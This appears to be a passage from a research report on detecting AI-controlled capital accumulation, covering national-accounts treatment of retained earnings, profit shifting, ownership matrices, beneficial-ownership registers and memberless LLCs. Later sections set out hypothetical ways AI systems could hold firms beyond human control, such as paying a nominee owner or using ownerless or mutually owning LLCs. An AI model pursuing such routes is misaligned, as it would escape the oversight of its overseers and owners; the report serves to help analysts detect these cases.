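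Statisticians can measure the profits of private corporations but often can't identify the owners. The Federal Reserve's *Data Tables* separate the market value of public companies from that of private ones, but this doesn't show who owns them. The IMF's *F.2 Asymmetric Treatment of Retained Earnings* reports a survey of 44 national accountants, about half of whom had data that could divide private companies' retained profit among domestic owners. When 13 economies later considered how they would make this division, only five said their existing data were good enough. One of the gaps was companies that publish no accounts.

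### Who does the saving when the owner is abroad

If an investor holds at least 10% of the votes in a company in another country, statisticians call the stake foreign direct investment. They treat the investor's share of any retained profit as reinvested earnings, which count as the investor's saving. They reason that an investor with that much influence could have taken the money and chose not to. Smaller foreign shareholders have little say, so their share of retained profit counts as the company's saving, and their gain appears only as a rise in the value of their shares. Domestic owners are treated like small foreign shareholders, even if they own the whole company.

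Suppose a company retains 100 in profits. A foreign parent owns 60% of it and thousands of foreigners own the rest. The company's saving is 40, and the parent's is 60. If the parent sells its stake to thousands of small investors, the company's saving rises to 100, although it still retains 100.

Foreign-owned companies in the United States reinvested $199.7 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Rest of the World; Foreign Direct Investment in U.S* (2026). That is almost as much as the year's discrepancy in the nonfinancial corporate accounts, and none of it counts as US corporate saving. An AI-run firm in Texas with a parent in Singapore could therefore retain billions of dollars without raising the US saving figure.

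Most of the IMF task team wanted retained earnings to be treated more consistently, and some members wanted to extend the reinvested-earnings rule to every shareholder. One argument was that any shareholder can turn retained profit into cash by selling shares. The main objection was that a company is a separate legal entity that makes its own saving decisions. If the rule covered every shareholder, corporate saving would be zero by definition, though statisticians could still publish the retained profit on another line. The experts left the main accounts unchanged and recommended extra tables, partly because most countries lacked the data.

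The United States tested a rough method for those tables. It estimates the part of share value that companies earn and keep each year as

(1 ÷ price–earnings ratio) − dividend yield

If shares trade at 25 times earnings and pay a 1.5% dividend, companies keep earnings equal to 2.5% of the share price, or $25 billion a year on $1 trillion of shares. That $25 billion includes money spent on buybacks, even though shareholders have received it. The draft *Earned Income Account* chapter of the IMF's new balance of payments manual still lists reinvested earnings under direct investment.

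### A profit of 100 kept in a shell

A software company in country A earns 100 from customers there. It pays the whole 100 in royalties to a shell in country B, a company with no staff that owns the software on paper. The shell pays no tax and keeps the money, and the software company reports a profit of zero. Where the saving appears depends on who owns the shell.

| Owner of the shell | Corporate saving in A | Corporate saving in B | Where else the 100 appears |
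|---|---|---|---|
| A company in A | 100 | 0 | |
| One person in A | 0 | 0 | Household saving in A |
| A company in country C | 0 | 0 | Corporate saving in C |
| Thousands of people in A, with small stakes | 0 | 100 | |
| One person in A, unknown to A's statisticians | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |

If the software company had domestic owners and had kept its own profit, A's corporate saving would have been 100 and B's zero. These figures are the same when a company in A owns the shell, so a large offshore profit need not distort corporate saving. Adding more shells doesn't change this if every country keeps good records, because under IMF guidance each company's reinvested earnings are attributed to its owner at each step up the chain.

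The last row assumes that B's statisticians know the owner is foreign. If a local lawyer holds the shares for a client and the statisticians mistake the lawyer for the owner, they will record 100 of corporate saving in B. Depending on the paperwork, the same money can appear as a company's saving, as a family's saving or not at all.

The shell can also send the money home as a loan. Suppose one person in A owns both companies, and the shell lends the 100 to the software company, which builds a data centre. In A's accounts, the company has no saving, has invested 100 and has borrowed 100 from abroad, which looks like an ordinary investment boom. In an earlier section, borrowing was evidence that someone outside the firm could have refused to fund it, but here the same person owns the lender. A group of AI-controlled firms could also lend to each other in this way, so an analyst needs to know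 who made a loan before treating it as a sign of outside control.

### How much profit moves to tax havens

Multinational companies also shift profit in other ways, such as charging their own subsidiaries artificial prices or high interest. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated total profit shifting by comparing foreign-owned and local companies in tax havens. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies made about €8 of pre-tax profit for every €1 they paid employees, while local companies made about €0.50. They assumed the ratios would be equal without profit shifting, so they counted €7.50 of every €8 as shifted. Worldwide, their estimate came to $616 billion, or 36% of the profit that multinationals booked outside their home countries.

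The latest update, *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of their foreign profits. Ireland received the most, $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands with $164 billion and Singapore with $132 billion. The fall in the share since 2018 came entirely from American companies, which shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023. The share for other countries' multinationals rose from 27% to 31%.

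Automation could undermine this method. Suppose a foreign company runs a real data centre in Ireland that makes €100 million of profit and pays €2 million in wages. At the local profit-to-wage ratio of 0.5, the method would expect €1 million of profit and count the other €99 million as shifted from elsewhere. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in equipment, industry and research could not explain the gap in 2015, when no firm was AI-run. Researchers would need to repeat that check once some firms had machines instead of staff, because profit that AI-run firms earned locally would otherwise be misclassified as tax avoidance.

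Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement* that, on average, 38% of the income on US companies' direct investment abroad from 1982 to 2016 should be attributed to production in the United States. Counting that income as US production shrinks the measured trade deficit and raises measured productivity growth in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when profit shifting was growing fast. It should change US corporate saving much less, because the profit that American parents left in their foreign subsidiaries already counted as theirs.

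Moving the profit back also lowers the labour share, the only column in the earlier comparison that distinguished AI-controlled accumulation. If a country records output of 1,000 and pay of 600, its labour share is 60%. Adding 20 of profit that companies had booked abroad lowers it to 58.8%. If companies brought profits home, the published labour share would therefore fall even without any automation.

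The two studies date the decline differently. Guvenen and colleagues find that profits shifted out of the United States waned after 2010, while Gidron and colleagues find that American companies' use of havens rose until 2018. Both may be right, because an American company can also move profit to a haven from Germany or Japan, which would affect only the second measure.

### Investment that passes through empty shells

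Luxembourg, with a little over half a million inhabitants, records about $4 trillion of foreign direct investment, as much as the United States. Damgaard, Elkjaer and Johannesen (2020), in *What Is Real and What Is Not in the Global FDI Network?*, estimated how much of the world's total goes into companies with no real business where they are registered. They worked in steps:

1. They took each country's reported investment from abroad and filled gaps with what other countries reported investing there.
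2. For countries that report shells separately, they used those figures.
3. For the rest, they estimated the real part from the size of the investment relative to GDP. In Sweden, where it is about 0.7 times GDP, 95% is real. In Luxembourg, where it is more than 60 times GDP, less than 5% is.

They estimated that about $15 trillion was in shells in 2017, almost 40% of the total, up from just over 30% in 2009. The estimate depends heavily on the third step. If countries that don't report shells had none, the figure would be $7.4 trillion, but that would mean treating every company in the Cayman Islands and Bermuda as a real local business. The $15 trillion is a stock of investment, not a yearly profit, and a dollar that passes through three shells is counted three times.

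The amount of capital attributed to shell companies also depends on how a shell is defined. When the Netherlands stopped counting companies with more than five employees as shells, it reclassified 250 businesses holding $750 billion as real. Statisticians also look at production and premises, but an AI-run firm with no staff and rented computing could easily look like a shell while serving thousands of customers.

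The paper appeared in a journal in 2024, but Damgaard and colleagues' own database still ends in 2017. International organisations are taking over some of the work. The IMF now publishes a dataset called *Special Purpose Entities (SPEs)*, its term for such shells. The new edition of the international guide to direct investment statistics (OECD, 2025) covers how to find shells within ownership chains and measure the investment passing through them.

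### Ireland's adjusted income

Irish GDP once grew 26% in one year. A Dublin economist called this "Alice in Wonderland economics", according to *2025 SNA / BPM7* (Tebrake, 2026), a set of IMF slides on the new standards. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) now publishes a modified version of gross national income (GNI), which is GDP adjusted for income that crosses borders. The figures for 2025 come from the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

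| Ireland, 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Net income owed abroad, including multinationals' profits | −172.4 |
| **GNI** | **430.0** |
| Depreciation of imported research and traded intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
| Depreciation of leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| **Modified GNI** | **334.0** |

Modified GNI is only 55.4% of GDP. The €172.4 billion includes reinvested earnings, so the second total already excludes a foreign parent's profit from Irish income. The next three lines cover what the ordinary accounting rules miss.

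The €16.3 billion is a real example of the shell company with thousands of small owners. Some companies have moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders stayed abroad. Few of those shareholders own 10%, so the companies' retained profit counts as Irish until the CSO subtracts it. That profit rose 38% in 2025. An analyst might have read the increase as Irish companies accumulating money for nobody's benefit, when the owners were people with brokerage accounts in other countries.

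Depreciation has a larger effect because gross saving includes it. A foreign-owned company in Ireland can have zero net saving and still add billions to gross saving through write-offs on patents. Ireland's gross national saving was €201 billion in 2025, according to the CSO's sector accounts, and the depreciation of intellectual property and leased aircraft was equal to about 40% of it. Households saved €24 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Irish households saved €24bn in 2024* (2026), or roughly an eighth of that year's national figure. Because of tax planning and aircraft leasing, Ireland closely fits the description of AI-controlled accumulation, in which companies do much of the saving, pay little in wages relative to their profits and seem to have no local owners.

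### An owner who can order a distribution

Offshore retention differs from AI-controlled accumulation because a human can demand the money held offshore and get it. National accounts can't show whether a human has this power, because the reinvested-earnings rule assumes it. Statisticians treat the investor as receiving all the income on the assumption that the investor controls the company's payouts, according to the IMF's *Identifying Superdividends and Establishing the Borderline Between Dividends and Withdrawal*. They do this even for a 10% stake, which is rarely enough to order a dividend alone. If AI systems took over a subsidiary and ignored its parent, statisticians would still record the parent as choosing to reinvest.

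Actual withdrawals are better evidence, and the Federal Reserve's figures for the second quarter of 2025 include a large one. The amounts below are at annual rates, net of what US companies paid or credited to foreign owners.

| US income from foreign companies, net, $ billion | 2025, first quarter | 2025, second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and other payouts | 422.5 | 679.2 |
| Reinvested earnings | 63.3 | −207.8 |
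| **Total** | **485.8** | **471.4** |

The total hardly changed, but owners took far more of it in cash. Foreign-owned companies in the United States were reinvesting about $200 billion a year, so the −$207.8 billion implies that American parents took out roughly everything their foreign subsidiaries earned that quarter. Some of the money may have come from Ireland. Foreign-owned companies there had reinvested €55.8 billion in the first quarter, more than four times their quarterly average since 2012, according to DBnomics' *Direct Investment in Ireland* (2025).

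Quarterly income figures are not very reliable. BEA's *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026) cut one quarter's balance of income with other countries from $23.9 billion to $3.4 billion. But the fall in reinvested earnings, about $68 billion before annualising, was more than three times the size of that revision.

The withdrawals may also explain the 2025 fall in dividends that looked like AI-controlled accumulation. The published dividend total is net of dividends received, so cash from a foreign subsidiary lowers it. Nonfinancial corporations' net dividends fell by $138.6 billion that year, and in the Federal Reserve's table the profit they kept abroad fell by $115.5 billion. Much of the apparent cut in dividends may therefore have come from parent companies collecting money from their foreign subsidiaries, which is a sign that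 the parents control them.

A dividend from an Irish subsidiary to its American parent is evidence that the parent's managers can get at the subsidiary's cash, but not that shareholders can get cash from the parent. The same question of whether owners can get the cash arises at every company in the chain until the money reaches a person.

The useful evidence about a private shell company would be whether it paid when its owner asked. If it covered a house, a divorce settlement or a tax bill soon after a request, then a person controls it, even if it pays out little in other years. A shell that has never paid anything is harder to judge, because its owner may never have asked.

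## Tracing ultimate owners through chains of companies

To determine whether an owner can take money out of a company, an analyst first has to identify the owner, who may be several companies up the ownership chain. This is easy when each company in the chain has a single shareholder, but most have several, some of which are other companies, and a chain of owners sometimes leads back to the company where it started.

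### Multiplying and adding stakes

Someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of a factory has a claim on 30% of the factory's profit. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) applies this rule to news websites. It starts with the company that registered each site and traces its shareholders, then their shareholders, multiplying the stakes along each branch, until no further shareholder has 1% or more.

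If several chains lead to the same person, their products add up. Let W be a table of companies' stakes in each other, in which row i, column j shows the fraction of company j that company i owns. Let H be a similar table of households' direct stakes, and U a table of households' total shares, which researchers call integrated ownership. A household's total share of a company is its direct stake, plus its total share of each corporate shareholder times that shareholder's stake:

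U = H + U × W

Solving for U gives

U = H(I − W)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse, which does the job of division. The formula equals H + HW + HW² + …, the sum of direct stakes, stakes held through one company, stakes held through two companies and so on. Economists use the same inverse to calculate how much steel an economy needs to make a car, including the steel in the machines that make the parts. *Keiretsu, Proportional Representation, and Input-Output Theory* (2024) applies it to companies that own each other.

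If the records are complete, the stakes in each company add up to one. Writing **1** for a row of ones,

**1**H + **1**W = **1**, so **1**H = **1**(I − W)

and therefore

**1**U = **1**(I − W)(I − W)⁻¹ = **1**

Every column of U sums to one, so households together own 100% of every company, however complex the chains are. This holds only if at least one chain from every company leads to a household. Pension funds, governments, nonprofits and foreigners need their own rows in H, or their stakes will seem to have no owner.

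A column that sums to less than one shows that part of the company has no traceable owner. Glattfelder and Battiston (2009), in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations*, note that recorded stakes fall short in this way when researchers can't identify some shareholders. If g is a row listing the fraction of each company's shares that has no recorded owner, then

**1**U = **1** − g(I − W)⁻¹

Suppose a household owns 30% of a software company and a holding company owns the other 70%. Other households own half of the holding company, and nobody knows who owns the rest. The software company's records are perfect, but only 65% of it (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) can be traced to households. If it keeps $10 million of profit, $3.5 million has no known owner. Adding up these amounts for every company would give the unassigned remainder proposed in an earlier section and show which companies it comes from.

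### A loop of two companies

Suppose company A owns all of company B, B owns 60% of A, and a household owns the other 40% of A.

| Owner | Stake in A | Stake in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% |
| B | 60% | 0 |
| Household | 40% | 0 |

Let a and b be the household's total shares of A and B. The household owns B only through A, so b = a. It owns 40% of A directly and the rest through B, so

a = 0.4 + 0.6 × b = 0.4 + 0.6 × a

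The solution is a = 1, so the household has a claim on 100% of the profits of both companies. No other person owns any part of either, so nobody else could receive the money.

The household would have to wait for it, though. If A pays out $100 million, the household gets $40 million and B gets $60 million. B passes its $60 million back to A, which pays it out again, and the household gets another $24 million. It has $64 million after two rounds and $78.4 million after three.

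Together, the companies declare much more in dividends than they earn from their own businesses. If A earns $100 million from its own business, B earns $50 million, and both immediately pay out everything they receive, A declares $375 million of dividends and B declares $275 million, but only $150 million reaches the household. An analyst therefore has to apply U to the profit each company earns from its own business, leaving out dividends from the other.

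The household's 40% of the votes isn't enough to force any of this. A's directors choose B's directors, and B has 60% of the votes in A, so whoever votes B's stake can keep A's board in place indefinitely. If AI systems made the decisions for both boards, the household would still own both companies but have no control over them.

Some laws block this arrangement. Delaware, for example, doesn't let a subsidiary vote its shares in a parent that owns most of it, so the household would have the only votes that count. But companies can form a loop without any of them owning most of another. If five companies each own 15% of each of the other four, they jointly have 60% of the votes in every company in the group. Outside shareholders have a claim on all the profits but can't outvote the managers if the managers vote together.

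Groups of Japanese companies called keiretsu had somewhat similar ownership loops. *Keiretsu, Proportional Representation, and Input-Output Theory* describes them as often behaving as if they owned themselves, with senior managers and bankers in control. An ownership loop is therefore poor evidence of AI control.

### Two companies that own each other completely

Now suppose that the household sells its 40% of A to B. Each company owns all of the other, and the equation for the household's share of A becomes

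a = 0 + 1 × a

which is true for any value of a. In matrix terms, I − W has no inverse. A dividend from A goes to B, which can only send it back, so the money never reaches a person.

Even a tiny outside stake makes the formula work again. If the household keeps 1% of A and B owns the other 99%, the household's total share is again 100%, but it would take 69 rounds of dividends for half the money to reach the household. The formula therefore classifies nearly identical companies as either wholly owned by a household or owned by nobody, depending on whether a person has kept a few shares.

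Researchers usually assume that the ownerless case does not occur. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, require that no group of companies be entirely controlled by its own members, and call this "a condition which is always fulfilled". The assumption was reasonable for the multinationals in their 2007 data. Partial loops were uncommon, with 2,219 pairs of companies holding shares in each other, accounting for 0.44% of the network's ownership links.

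Anyone looking for AI-controlled accumulation would have to drop this assumption. Before inverting the matrix, they could search for groups of companies whose shares all belong to other members of the group, remove them from W, and list them by name. Any company partly owned by such a group would then show a shortfall in its traced ownership. An analyst should report this separately from shortfalls due to missing records, because only those would shrink with a better database. National accounts wouldn't help to find such a group, because dividends between its members would cancel out and all its profit would count as saving.

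### Who profits and who decides

An investor can control a business with a claim on less than half of its profit, even when the chain of ownership has no loop. In an example from *Keiretsu, Proportional Representation, and Input-Output Theory*, one investor has $400 and another has $500. If both invest directly in a business, the second investor has the majority. Suppose instead that the first investor puts $400 into a holding company and the second puts in $200. This holding company buys two-thirds of the business, and another holding company buys the rest with the second investor's remaining $300. The first investor now controls the larger holding company, and through it the business, with a claim on only 44% of the profit.

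This form of control depends on the holding company casting all its votes as one block. If it split them in proportion to its own shareholders' wishes, the $500 investor would win with five-ninths of the votes. In a larger example of five companies with partial loops, an investor has a claim on 62% of the top company's profit but only 18% of the bottom company's. That investor controls all five companies if each votes as a block, but only the top one if they split their votes.

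Different methods of estimating control can give completely different results. Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020) illustrate this in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* with a company that has three shareholders. P owns 40%, Q owns 30%, and a holding company owns 30%. Q and another investor, R, each own half of the holding company. Mizuno and colleagues assume that Q and R are equally likely to control the holding company, and that when no one has a majority in the main company, each block of votes is equally likely to be decisive.

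| Shareholder | Claim on profit | Control if only majorities count | Chance of control, Mizuno and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | None | 1 in 6 |
| Q | 45% | None | 2 in 3 |
| R | 15% | None | 1 in 6 |

If Q prevails in the holding company, Q has 60% of the votes and decides everything. P has almost as large a claim on the profit as Q but a quarter of the chance of control. R has the same chance of control as P but a much smaller claim on the profit.

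Tracing income and tracing control are therefore different tasks. For income, the formula gives a single answer if the records are complete and every company has an ownership chain to a person. For control, *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods into six families, each of which defines power differently. It notes that any method with a fixed threshold overlooks minority shareholders and intermediaries, who may have real influence.

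Intermediaries matter because they can vote shares without a claim on the profit. Mizuno and colleagues cite an estimate that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were together the largest owner of 88% of S&P 500 companies in 2015. The profit on those shares belongs to the funds' clients. If a fund manager let AI systems decide how to vote, the systems would have some control over hundreds of companies without any change in W, H or U.

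### What the databases contain

Most studies of ownership networks rely on Orbis, a commercial database of company records from around the world. The 2007 edition had about 37 million companies and people but only 13 million ownership links. Each link joins two of them, so at least 11 million had no recorded owners or holdings. Later editions are larger, and Mizuno and colleagues used 2016 data on 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders.

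Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that Orbis does not list all of a company's shareholders, especially those with very small stakes. Coverage of private companies also depends on what each country's registers publish, so a shortfall in U partly reflects how open a country's records are. Small new companies with no staff are the most likely to be missing.

The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that regulators use to identify the parties to financial trades, has better records but covers fewer companies. Its records name a company's direct and ultimate parents, defined as the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts. They don't give ownership percentages, so nobody can calculate U from them, and they trace the chain only to the last company, not to a person. A company can also report that it has no parent because no known person controls it. This is usually true of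 listed companies with scattered shareholders, so it would be a weak sign of AI control.

Vitali and colleagues carried out the best-known study of control. They started with 43,060 multinationals in Orbis and traced their shareholders and subsidiaries to build a network of about 600,000 companies and people. They treated a shareholder with more than half of a company's shares as having full control and all other shareholders as having none. By this measure, 737 shareholders had 80% of the control over the multinationals' revenue. A group of 147 companies linked by shareholdings, about three-quarters of them financial, had nearly 40%.

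Ownership loops made the calculation difficult because the same control was counted repeatedly. In a test network of six firms, each worth 1, the standard formula gave one firm a total value of 55, counting its own value and everything it controlled. Vitali and colleagues' correction reduced this to 4.7. They also corrected a result in which an outside firm with a small stake in the loop seemed to control all of it. For income, the equivalent result is right, because an outside owner with a small stake can receive all of a loop's income, as the household that kept 1% of company A did.

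Faust (2014), in *"Global Corporate Control"?*, makes the main criticism of the ranking. He argues that it apparently credits banks with shares that their fund-management subsidiaries hold for clients. Deutsche Bank's fund business managed €944 billion in 2012, but the bank earned only fees on this money, which belonged to savers, insurers and pension funds and would still have been theirs if the bank had failed. Faust also found no sign that banks direct how all their funds vote. Barclays, which came top of the ranking, owned a huge fund manager until it sold the business to BlackRock in 2009.

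Majority thresholds are the other weakness, though they affect Vitali and colleagues' list of who has control more than their finding that control is concentrated. When Vitali and colleagues tried two rules that give minority shareholders some control, they needed 763 and 648 shareholders instead of 737 to reach 80%. But Mizuno and colleagues, who allow for coalitions, find that governments have more control than earlier work suggested and financial firms have less.

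*Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) traces ownership in the opposite direction, from investors down to the businesses that use their money. Companies raise 7% of the world's equity and 9% of its corporate bond finance through subsidiaries in tax havens, and official statistics assign these securities to the haven. For example, when the oil company Petrobras borrowed through a Cayman Islands subsidiary, the statistics recorded an investment in the Cayman financial sector instead of the Brazilian energy sector.

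Coppola and colleagues used seven commercial sources to match each security with the issuer's ultimate parent. This raised the estimate of American holdings of Chinese shares in 2017 from $154 billion to about $700 billion. Most of the difference came from companies like Alibaba, whose foreign investors own shares in a shell company in a place such as the Cayman Islands. The shell's claim on the Chinese business rests largely on contracts, because China restricts foreign ownership in some industries. A table of shareholdings would omit those contracts and assign the profit to whoever holds the Chinese company's shares.

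Their method could show that a Cayman shell raises money for a data-centre company in another country. It couldn't show who owns the data-centre company, because it traces ownership only as far as the corporate parent.

### Registers of beneficial owners

Many countries require companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, to a register. These registers are meant to catch money launderers, but a complete one would also supply the rows of H that commercial databases lack.

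The European Union used to require its members to open these registers to everyone, but in November 2022 its Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted public access infringed fundamental rights, according to Mondaq's *Malta Implements First Phase of AMLD6*. The EU's new anti-money-laundering rules, adopted in 2024, give access to people who can show a "legitimate interest". They also require each country to keep a central, machine-readable register and to check that its contents are accurate and up to date, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

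The new rules take effect in stages, on dates given in eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)* and Kyckr's *EU UBO Register Access 6AMLD Guide 2026*.

| Deadline | What EU countries must have in place |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | Access for people with a legitimate interest |
| July 10, 2026 | Rules on the further development of the registers |
| November 10, 2026 | Answers to access requests within 12 working days |
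| July 10, 2027 | Most of the rest of the directive |

In September 2025 the European Commission warned 11 countries, including Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, that they had missed the first deadline, Law360 (2025) reported. Czechia closed its public register completely that December until it could put the new system in place. Malta brought its second set of rules into force on time in July 2026.

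Journalists, civil society groups and academics no longer have to prove their interest case by case, but Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* notes that this applies only if their work is connected to money laundering or the crimes behind it. An economist counting AI-run firms would probably still have to prove their interest individually.

The EU's definition also leaves gaps. The usual threshold for a beneficial owner is 25% of the company, according to FEBIS's *Beneficial Ownership*. A company with five equal owners has nobody above that level, and such companies normally report their senior managers instead. If an AI-run firm did the same, the register would name someone who signs its documents but may have no claim on its profit.

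The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies and US citizens. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already supplied (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

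Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, thinks the exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent, because FinCEN created it and the act itself remains law. For now, a company that AI systems run from Delaware doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it. American researchers are further from having the register that Piketty and colleagues called for than they were in 2024.

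### What a nominee would conceal

A nominee is a person who holds shares in their own name for someone else. Suppose AI systems control a company that keeps $10 million in profit a year, and they pay a retired teacher $50,000 a year to appear as its sole owner. She has agreed never to vote against the managers or ask for a dividend.

| Where an analyst looks | What they find |
|---|---|
| Share register | One human owner with 100% |
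| U = H(I − W)⁻¹ | A column that sums to one, with no shortfall |
| Register of beneficial owners | The teacher's name |
| Distributional accounts built from registers | $10 million of income for the teacher |
| The teacher's bank account | $50,000 |

Only the bank account reveals the arrangement. Ownership records would be complete and possibly even legally correct. The nominee conceals her agreement not to use her rights, and that agreement makes this a case of AI-controlled accumulation.

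*How to Count AIs* proposes AI-run corporations whose legal owners would have to be identifiable humans. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate, so that a court could trace any action to the corporation and then to its owners. The certificates would make it much harder to hide which company did something, but they wouldn't show whether the owners were free to give orders.

An investigator could look for signs that an owner is a nominee, such as owning companies far beyond their means, being listed as the owner of many unrelated firms, or having signed away their votes. Tax officials would have an advantage because they could compare the profit attributed to a person with what that person spends. But ordinary criminals and tax evaders use nominees too, so finding one would only establish that someone or something else was in charge, usually another human.

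An AI system would also find it harder than a human would to hold a nominee to the agreement. A human client who has paid a nominee can sometimes go to court to claim the shares. An AI system can't own shares or sue, so it would need a person or another company to hold the agreement for it. That company would need its own owner, unless it took one of the unusual legal forms that have none. The teacher might then sell the company or replace its directors, and a court would have good reason to side with her. If she succeeded and got the money, the company would no longer be under AI control.

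## Companies without owners and crypto treasuries run by software

The teacher who posed as an owner could turn against the AI systems that paid her because the law regarded the company as hers. A company with no owner would remove that risk. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that a program can't own anything because the law treats it as property. But a company can own assets, sign contracts and go to court, so the practical question is whether someone can leave a program in charge of a company that no human owns or controls.

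### A company whose last member leaves

The likeliest legal form is the American limited liability company (LLC). Its owners, called members, can write almost any rules they like into a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses this freedom in four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
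3. The founder gives the company the computers and the rights to the software.
4. The founder withdraws, so that the company has no members.

The agreement still binds the company to the program, and no person has the right to change it. The state can still regulate the company or ask a court to dissolve it. The program can be simple, such as one that resells cloud storage. It needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. It would pay people to do physical work. LoPucki relays Bayern's example of software that runs a network of vending machines and pays contractors to install and stock them.

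The weak point is the founder's withdrawal, because most LLC laws dissolve a company that goes too long without members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, and the Delaware Code give these limits:

| Law | Time a company can go without members | Can the operating agreement change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, a model for state laws | 90 days | Yes, on Bayern's reading |
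| New York | 180 days | Yes |
| Delaware | 90 days, in which the last member's representative must agree to continue | Yes |
| Virginia | No default limit | Not needed |

If an agreement can replace 90 days with any period, a founder could choose a thousand years.

### Whether courts would accept it

The main critic, Scherer (2018), argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same sentence allows exceptions where the context requires them, and that another section of the law sets out when a company without members can continue. Several states let people form a company before it has any members.

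Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a court. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human owns the company. The neighbours have suffered no legal wrong, and it is hard to say who should get the house if a judge undoes the sale. Lawyers once considered single-owner companies improper too, and they are now routine.

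Bayern's replies prove that a company can exist without members for a while, but not that it can do so indefinitely. The rules on forming companies without members exist for lawyers who keep ready-made companies "on the shelf" for later clients, and a judge could reasonably conclude that legislators intended to allow only short periods without members. LoPucki takes the danger of such companies very seriously, but doubts Bayern's reading of both the New York law and the uniform act.

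If the argument failed, the company would be dissolved, but it would continue to exist while it settled its affairs. This can take years, and Bayern thinks a program could control the company during that time as well.

### Ways around the membership rule

A founder who doubts that a company can exist without members can, for example, set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then withdraw from both. The two companies then own each other completely, like the pair in the previous section. Each has a member, so the rule on memberless companies doesn't apply. Typical LLC laws have no equivalent of Delaware's ban on a subsidiary voting its parent's shares, and the companies wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their agreements leave every decision to the program. LoPucki accepts that this version could work.

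Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. In Bayern's example, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join the company, and the agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to promise to vote no every time, though 11 would be enough. At most 980 members could then vote yes, so no change can pass.

| Method | Members on paper | Main weakness |
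|---|---|---|
| The last member leaves | None | The law may dissolve the company |
| Two companies own each other | Each other | A court might look past the arrangement |
| Strangers with an unreachable majority | 1,000 people | A member might sue to dissolve a deadlocked company |
| A false name | One person | It is fraud |

The company with 1,000 members is the hardest for an analyst to recognise. As with the nominee, the ownership records would look complete. Only the operating agreement shows that the members can't access the money, and companies don't have to file it with the state. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member sues, but seldom do, and the founder could pay members to promise not to sue.

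Bayern's argument needs only one state to allow any of these methods, because other states normally leave a company's internal rules to the state that formed it. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues look for equivalents in German, Swiss and English law.

### Algorithmic entities

LoPucki calls a company of this kind an algorithmic entity only if a program makes all its decisions without human participation and nobody, including the program's author, can still modify the program. An AI-run firm need not meet either condition.

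LoPucki suggests that people might give up control of a company and its money to commit terrorism, to promote their own products or attack opponents, or to pursue philanthropy, since charities often ignore what donors asked for. A founder could also program the company to send its spare cash to the founder. That money would reach a human every year, but the founder couldn't demand any cash the program kept. The company would therefore still be a case of AI-controlled accumulation, though it would accumulate less.

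In 2018, LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of IBM's Watson, then a leading AI system, might cost $500,000 to $1 million. A founder today could rent a far more capable model by the hour, so price no longer limits who could try this.

LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to find such companies, because most American states don't ask who controls the companies they register. States also compete to register companies. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from this business in 2005, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. LoPucki concludes that regulation could be effective only if this competition ended, and doubts that it will.

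### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's lower house approved such a bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. A law that only says AI is not a person has little effect on Bayern's method, because the legal person is the company.

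A bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly would go further and bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and from owning or controlling property. Assets that an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for developing or deploying it. If courts applied this to a memberless company, the founder would own its capital again, whether or not they could still reach it. Statisticians could then attribute the profit to the founder, and creditors could sue the founder. The bill would be harder to apply to a Virginia company that only does business in Ohio.

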